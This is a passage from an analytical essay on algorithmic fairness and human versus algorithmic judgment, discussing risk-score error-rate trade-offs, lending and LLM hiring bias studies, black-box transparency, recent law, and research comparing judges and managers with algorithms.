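| Share of the rearrested missed | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, but harmless people in Group A are more than twice as likely to get one as harmless people in the other group.

No cleverer program can escape this. Let *p* be the share of a group who are rearrested, *t* the share of those people whom the score flags, and *v* the share of flags that are correct. Correct flags then make up *pt* of the group, so wrong flags make up *pt*(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing by the harmless share, 1 − *p*, gives the rate at which harmless people are flagged:

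*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

If *v* and *t* are the same in two groups but *p* differs, this rate must differ too, unless the score produces no false alarms or correctly flags nobody. Alexandra Chouldechova published this argument in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a related result for scores with many levels in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). In the Broward data, about 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were arrested again, so a conflict was unavoidable.

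A model built entirely on sound theory, with no spurious correlations, would run into the same conflict, and so would a judge sorting defendants by instinct. An agency could even out the error rates by setting a different cutoff for each race, but then it would be treating people at equal risk differently because of their race. The formula also leaves open whether rearrest is a fair measure of crime. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, the same conduct will lead to more arrests there, and a perfectly calibrated score will reproduce that disparity.

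### Are lenders' algorithms fairer than their staff?

Policy Options (2024) cites a 2021 investigation by The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, which found that Black applicants in the US were 80 percent more likely to be denied a mortgage than comparable white applicants. But the public data behind that figure did not include credit scores, and the figure does not distinguish denials by algorithms from denials by loan officers.

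Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) avoided both problems in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* by studying mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, guarantee against default. The fee for the guarantee depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. Since the lender doesn't bear the default risk, two borrowers in the same fee band should pay the same rate, and a gap between them cannot be a charge for that risk. Black and Latino borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more on loans to buy a house and 0.036 more on refinancing. Lenders that used algorithms also charged them more, but the gap was about 40 percent smaller than at face-to-face lenders.

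The version published in 2022 is less favourable to algorithms. In it, the gaps were similar at the two kinds of lender for Fannie and Freddie loans, and smaller at the algorithmic lenders only for some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. Smith is right that automated lending can produce unequal prices, but the evidence does not show that it is worse than what it replaced.

A marker can also be predictive and still have unequal effects. The ACLU of San Diego cites a 2020 report that the online lender Upstart charged more to borrowers who had attended Howard, a historically Black university. A person's college may well help predict future income, but in the US it also carries a good deal of information about race.

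### Which way do language models lean?

In his January 2026 article for Mind Matters, Smith writes that hiring systems built on LLMs produce results biased by race and sex. He names no study there. Several exist, but their findings differ on which groups are disadvantaged.

An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had five models score about 361,000 made-up résumés with randomly assigned names and qualifications. The models gave women higher scores than similar men, and Black men lower scores than similar white men. These differences could shift a candidate's chance of being hired by an estimated one to three percentage points. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, had 22 models choose between a man and a woman for 70 occupations, swapping the names so that neither sex had better résumés. The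 models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time. They also tended to choose whoever came first in the prompt, an arbitrary basis for hiring, like the markers Smith mocks.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, to hiring prompts for language models. They report gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percent, in favour of women over men and Black candidates over white ones. Telling the models not to discriminate had worked in simpler tests but no longer worked with these details added.

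Wilson and Caliskan had found nearly the reverse in 2024, using models that match résumés to job descriptions. The models favoured white-sounding names in 85 percent of tests and women's names in only 11 percent. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the model, the task and the wording of the prompt, and all of these models are now old. An employer can't learn from any of these papers which groups its own system favours, so it has to test the system.

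### Does it matter whether anyone can look inside?

Smith complains in his OUPblog post that nobody can scoff at a pattern hidden in a black box, which applies to both secret models and overly complex ones. Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, find both kinds especially worrying in criminal cases, where a person's liberty can be at stake. But the remedy depends on the kind of model. A court can order a company to reveal a secret, as Chesterman observes, but an order won't make a deep-learning system comprehensible. Berk's forest is complex but open, while COMPAS is secret. Its basic inputs are known, but the company mostly keeps their weights to itself, according to Stanford Rewired's *Data and Discretion*.

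The case of Eric Loomis shows how secrecy can harm a defendant. In 2013 he pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail with probation. The judge gave him six years in prison, citing his COMPAS scores, the seriousness of the crime and his record. Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the software had calculated the scores, and nobody can say how much the scores added to his sentence. Eaglin recounts in *Opening the Black Box* that the state's supreme court rejected his challenge in 2016 but told judges to expect a standard warning about such scores.

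Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, warned in Duke Today's *Opening the Lid on Criminal Sentencing Software* (2017) that even a simple clerical error can keep a prisoner from getting parole. A prisoner who can see the record has some hope of catching the mistake.

Outsiders can often measure unequal treatment of groups without seeing the algorithm. ProPublica did this for COMPAS without the formula, using scores, arrest records and each defendant's race. Smith wants the law, if necessary, to let people check the data that algorithms use about them and to give them enough information to test for illegal disparate impact. Both are possible without publishing the code. They wouldn't satisfy his broader moral objection, though, because an employer could disclose everything and still judge people by traits they share with a group.

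Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues go further in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), arguing that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect than it is in people. A recruiter who turns down a woman can offer a plausible reason afterwards, perhaps sincerely, and nobody can rerun the decision with a man's name on the résumé. An auditor can rerun an algorithm's decision this way, and can also examine the training data and the outcome that the designers chose to predict. The LLM studies support this, since no one could put 361,000 résumés in front of a human recruiter. Asking the models for their reasons is less useful. Karvonen and Marks found that the models' written reasoning gave no sign of the bias in their choices.

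The argument depends on companies keeping the records and letting someone examine them. Kleinberg and colleagues say so themselves, and on this point they and Smith want much the same thing.

There is a case for openness in prison sentencing that doesn't depend on error rates. Chesterman notes that doctors may prescribe a drug that works even if nobody knows why, but a court's decision is legitimate partly because of the reasons given for it. The statistician David Spiegelhalter sees no practical difference between a judge who uses an algorithm and one who follows sentencing guidelines, except that guidelines are public, clear and open to democratic debate, according to The Irish Times' *Beware the rise of the black box algorithm* (2022). That is an important difference, because a secret score would lack these qualities even if it were more accurate than the guidelines.

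### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act will impose duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring, credit scoring, and life and health insurance, but not car insurance. Most of these duties were to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

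EU data protection law already gives people something close to the access Smith asks for. A phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract of €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator has to weigh that against the person's rights.

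In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific main reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. It is not enough to say that an applicant fell short of a qualifying score. Under the official commentary on the rule, lenders must disclose the real reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. An American version of Yongqianbao would therefore have to tell applicants if their phone batteries were a main reason it turned them down, but it would not have to explain why batteries matter.

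Disparate-impact law has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases the lowest priority, although job applicants can still sue. Some states and cities have added protections. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit comparing selection rates by sex and race, the same calculation that gave 0.25 for the website. Since January 2026 Illinois has banned the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, and it specifically forbids using postcodes as a proxy for race. California's rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, so the data should be available if an applicant sues.

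In the closely watched lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he was rejected for all of the more than 100 jobs he applied for through Workday's hiring software. In 2024 a federal judge in California let him sue Workday itself, on the theory that it acts as an agent of the employers who use its tools. In May 2025 she let him pursue the age-discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

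## Do people decide better than the algorithms?

Smith wants people kept in these decisions, and he has described three different roles for them. In *The paradox of big data*, he concludes that models are more likely to be reliable if experts help choose the variables. In the post for Oxford University Press, people look over the patterns a program has found and scoff at the absurd ones. In the January 2025 Mind Matters podcast, people make the predictions themselves, "Not perfectly" but in "a reasonable way."

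Predicting requires a person to judge each applicant or defendant, but choosing a model's variables does not. An expert could pick the variables for a credit score, or remove a silly one, and leave every loan decision to a computer. So evidence that judges predict badly doesn't count against letting experts choose variables, nor does a good expert-built model show that judges predict well. In the podcast, Smith was also comparing people with LLMs. He did not say there that people beat ordinary risk scores, which is the claim most researchers have tested.

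### Smith's comparison of investment funds

Smith's own figures on people and machines come from the stock market. His analysis in Scientific American's *Don't Trust AI for Important Things Such As Investment Decisions* compares the publicly available AI-driven funds launched since October 2017 with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

| | Fully automated | Some human involvement |
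|---|---|---|
| Funds | 11 | 43 |
| Funds that beat the S&P 500 | 0 | 10 |
| Average return per year | −1.8% | 7.1% |
| S&P 500 return per year | 7.6% | 12.4% |
| Shortfall, in percentage points | 9.4 | 5.3 |
| Funds since closed | 6 | 25 |

The funds with human involvement did less badly than the automated ones, as Smith would expect. But some of the gap may come from different market conditions, because the funds opened and closed at different times. The index itself returned 7.6 percent a year in one comparison and 12.4 percent in the other. One of the automated funds, MIND, was also a global fund, so an American index was an odd benchmark for it. Smith included no funds run entirely by people, and many of those trail the index too, so the table can't show that people invest better than programs.

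We could learn little about loans or bail from even a perfect comparison of funds. When a fund finds a real pattern in share prices, rivals are looking for the same one, and their trades move the price until the pattern is no longer profitable. A borrower who has missed three payments doesn't become a safer risk when other lenders notice. Applicants can learn to game a score, but they don't compete away its predictive value as traders do with a price pattern.

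### Judges and the people they jail

Bail is a better test because a judge deciding whether to release someone before trial is mainly supposed to predict whether that person will miss court or commit a crime. But researchers can observe this only for the people the judge releases.

Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. Twenty of them make threats in the courtroom, and 12 of those 20 would miss their court date if released. Of the other 80, eight would. The judge jails the 20 and releases the 80, and 10 percent of those released miss their court date. A researcher who has only the paperwork might assume that the jailed defendants would have missed court at the same rate, predict two failures among them instead of 12, and conclude that the judge had jailed mostly harmless people. An employer has the same problem, since it never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done.

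Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues got around much of this in a 2018 study of New York City. Cases there are assigned to judges more or less at random, yet the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. The researchers therefore started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, since their behaviour after release was on record. They had an algorithm choose which of these defendants to jail until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges, then compared its results with those judges' results. In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021), Ludwig and Mullainathan describe the method and say it confirms that algorithms can predict risk much more accurately than judges.

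In the study's simulations, the algorithm could have cut crime, which here mostly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. It could have reduced racial disparities at the same time. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, explains that the judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offenses and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, which suggests that inconsistency was part of the problem.

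These results come from simulations, which still required some guesswork about the people whom even lenient judges jailed. Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Replacing judges with an algorithm where they made such mistakes improved the results, but replacing them everywhere did so only under some views of how to weigh crime against jail.

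Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges received an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. They compared each judge with the algorithm when both released the same share of people, because a judge who prefers to release more people will see more missed court dates even if that judge is no worse at telling who is risky.

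Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than they would have by overriding at random. These estimates rely on extrapolating from lenient judges' cases to people whom other judges had jailed, but several methods of extrapolation gave similar results.

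The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They had similar backgrounds to their colleagues, except that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, and they used the recorded facts in much the same way. They differed in how they used facts that the algorithm didn't have. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors, which predict a good deal. In a survey, the weaker judges also gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges cared more about mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail.

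This is evidence against the idea that an ordinary judge predicts well enough to overrule a score. It does show that a skilled person can add something, but a court would first have to find out which of its judges are skilled, and it couldn't tell from their years of experience.

### Scores that did not help

Other evidence is more favourable to Smith. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked people recruited online, with no particular expertise, to read short descriptions of defendants and predict who would be arrested again. The recruits did about as well as COMPAS, the commercial score at the centre of the argument over racial differences in error rates. A simple rule that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions also did about as well.

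Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues replied in 2020 that the experiment had made the task too easy. Dressel and Farid told participants after each answer whether they were right, and judges never get feedback that quickly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people were considerably less accurate without this feedback. The descriptions also contained only relevant facts, whereas a judge has to find those facts in police reports, victim statements and other material.

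Lin's objection doesn't apply to the two-variable rule, which is the more useful result for Smith. That result supports letting experts choose a few sensible variables, but not having people make the predictions, because a rule that combines two numbers is itself an algorithm, though one that anybody can check.

It also isn't evidence against the sort of data mining that Smith attacks, because COMPAS seems to be close to a simple weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one advanced machine-learning tool in use for predicting crime, Richard Berk's random forest for Pennsylvania's parole board. Berk's Philadelphia probation model is another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed evidence that machine learning beats older methods at this task, perhaps because there are few variables.

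The best way to find out whether a score helps judges is to show it to them in some cases, chosen at random, and not in others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used score based on age and eight facts about criminal history. In interim data from 1,891 cases, the judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation about 70 percent of the time without seeing it and about 75 percent after seeing it. Seeing it did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the recommendations alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble.

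This may be partly because of where officials set the cutoff. In the cases that the judge decided without the PSA, the PSA recommended cash bail 36.5 percent of the time, while the judge required it 25.2 percent of the time. A score could rank defendants well and still do badly on this test if the people who turned it into recommendations were too strict. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference by holding the release rate fixed, which is one reason the two studies' results can differ so much. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that an LLM did worse than the judge, but a result from 2024 is weak evidence about current models.

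In Utah, the same score was more lenient than the judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from a similar trial in four counties. Judges required cash bail against the score's recommendation in 52.7 percent of all cases when they did not see the score, and in 46.1 percent when they did. Counting correct predictions cannot settle whether that was an improvement, because the answer also depends on how much harm one thinks cash bail does. The more harmful one thinks it is, the stronger the case for showing judges the score.

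Ludwig and Mullainathan also list cases in which algorithms disappointed. A review of 19 risk tools used in prisons and probation found them moderately accurate at best. In some places, decisions drifted back to their old pattern within a few years of an algorithm's introduction. Elsewhere, tools failed to reduce pretrial detention as policymakers had hoped. Smith could cite all of this as evidence, but the two economists blame "shoddy construction," not data mining. For instance, builders predict rearrest when the judge also cares about remorse or just punishment, or they ignore the fact that outcomes are missing for people in jail. If the economists are right, better-built algorithms could succeed. They have an interest in saying so, since they helped to build one for New York City.

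The effect of that tool depended heavily on the judges who received its recommendations. It recommended release for 83.9 percent of Black defendants and 83.5 percent of white defendants, but the judges' decisions left a gap of three percentage points in favour of white defendants. In Virginia, too, judges who departed from a sentencing tool tended to give Black defendants longer sentences, according to research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac.

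Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation of leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases, and suggests that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who releases someone on a tool's advice can presumably share the blame if the release goes wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

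Berk's 2017 study of Pennsylvania's parole board is more encouraging about people and algorithms working together. The board received his forecasts but still made the final decisions. The forecasts left the overall release rate about the same but changed which prisoners the board released, and rearrests appeared to fall. The study was not a full randomised trial, though, and Berk was assessing forecasts he had helped to create.

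### Managers and interviewers

Managers who overrule hiring tests seem much like most of the judges. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs similar to call-centre work or data entry. Applicants answered a long questionnaire about their skills and personality, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. The company that made the test had found the most useful questions by comparing earlier answers with later job performance. This is fairly close to what Smith calls data mining, though the questions were at least about the job.

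Half the workers in these firms left within 99 days, so the researchers used time in the job as their main measure of a good hire. Workers stayed longer after a site introduced the test. Among those who had already left, workers rated green had lasted 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had lasted 18 days longer than those rated red. Managers could still hire whomever they liked, and those who more often passed over a higher-rated applicant for a lower-rated one hired workers who quit sooner.

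The researchers considered whether these managers were giving up some loyalty to get more productive workers, and found no sign of it in the firms that recorded output per hour. But the test didn't predict output either, so a firm that cared mainly about speed would have learned little from the colours. The data also show who was hired but not who received an offer, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would look like one who had ignored the test.

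In a more recent experiment, described in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every interview, together with a standardised test, and decided whom to hire. The jobs were all entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

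The 2025 version of *Voice AI in Firms* reports that AI interviews raised job offers by 12 percent, job starts by 18 percent and the number of people still in the job after 30 days by 17 percent. Professional recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. But technical faults disrupted about 7 percent of the AI interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes from AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

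In the July 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel describe the AI as a way of collecting information for people to use, so the result doesn't show that software chooses staff better than people do. Unlike Gild's manga site, an interview about the job is obviously connected with the work, whoever asks the questions, and the recruiters could judge the answers for themselves. The result is encouraging for having AI collect information while people decide, but it doesn't show whether the recruiters decided better than a score would have.

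### People see patterns too

Smith's own work raises another difficulty for him. In *The big data delusion*, he describes humans as "Hard-wired to look for patterns" because ancestors who noticed useful ones were more likely to survive, and he complains of "our inherited infatuation with patterns." If people so readily see meaning in coincidences, it is not obvious why they should be trusted to predict who will commit a crime.

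Judges can be swayed by events that have nothing to do with the case before them, whereas a program that relies on an irrelevant variable at least uses it the same way every day. In Angelova and colleagues' study, the weaker judges became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the unrelated case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite research finding that Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6 percent longer after unexpected losses by the state university's football team.

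Smith's best reply is that a person can ask whether a pattern makes sense, which is a real advantage if people stop to do it. A committee reviewing the variables in a credit score has time to argue about each one and check whether it has predicted anything. A judge with a queue of bail cases has less chance to question a hunch.

So the reply applies better to choosing variables and inspecting patterns than to predicting what one person will do. But the studies of overrides don't test inspection. The managers saw a colour and the judges saw a recommendation, and both groups overrode what they saw for particular people. Nobody asked them to remove an absurd variable from the model and then checked whether its predictions improved.

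In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan object to comparing a model with a single human mind. Firms and universities rarely leave hiring, credit or admissions to one person's instinct. They have rules, divide responsibilities among several people, and provide ways to challenge mistakes, partly because individuals are inconsistent and biased. On this view, Berk is right that nobody can inspect a judge's intuition, but that is a reason to make judges explain their decisions and allow appeals, and software should face the same demands.

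They give the example of an automated system for deciding whether ill people qualified for a state-funded carer. One question asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee. A reviewer with the power to depart from the form could see at once that the answer defeated the question's purpose. Similarly, a loan applicant can tell a loan officer that the credit file contains an error, but an online form may have nowhere to report it. Hearing what the data left out is a fourth job for people, and it doesn't require them to be good at forecasting.

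How well this argument fits depends on the decision. In the Utah trial, a judge made the bail decision alone from the police officer's statement and the file, with no hearing or lawyers, although a later hearing could change the result. Comparing that judge with a score seems fair enough. But when a bank replaces its loan officers with software, the software might predict repayment better than they did and still be a poor replacement if applicants can no longer get mistakes corrected.
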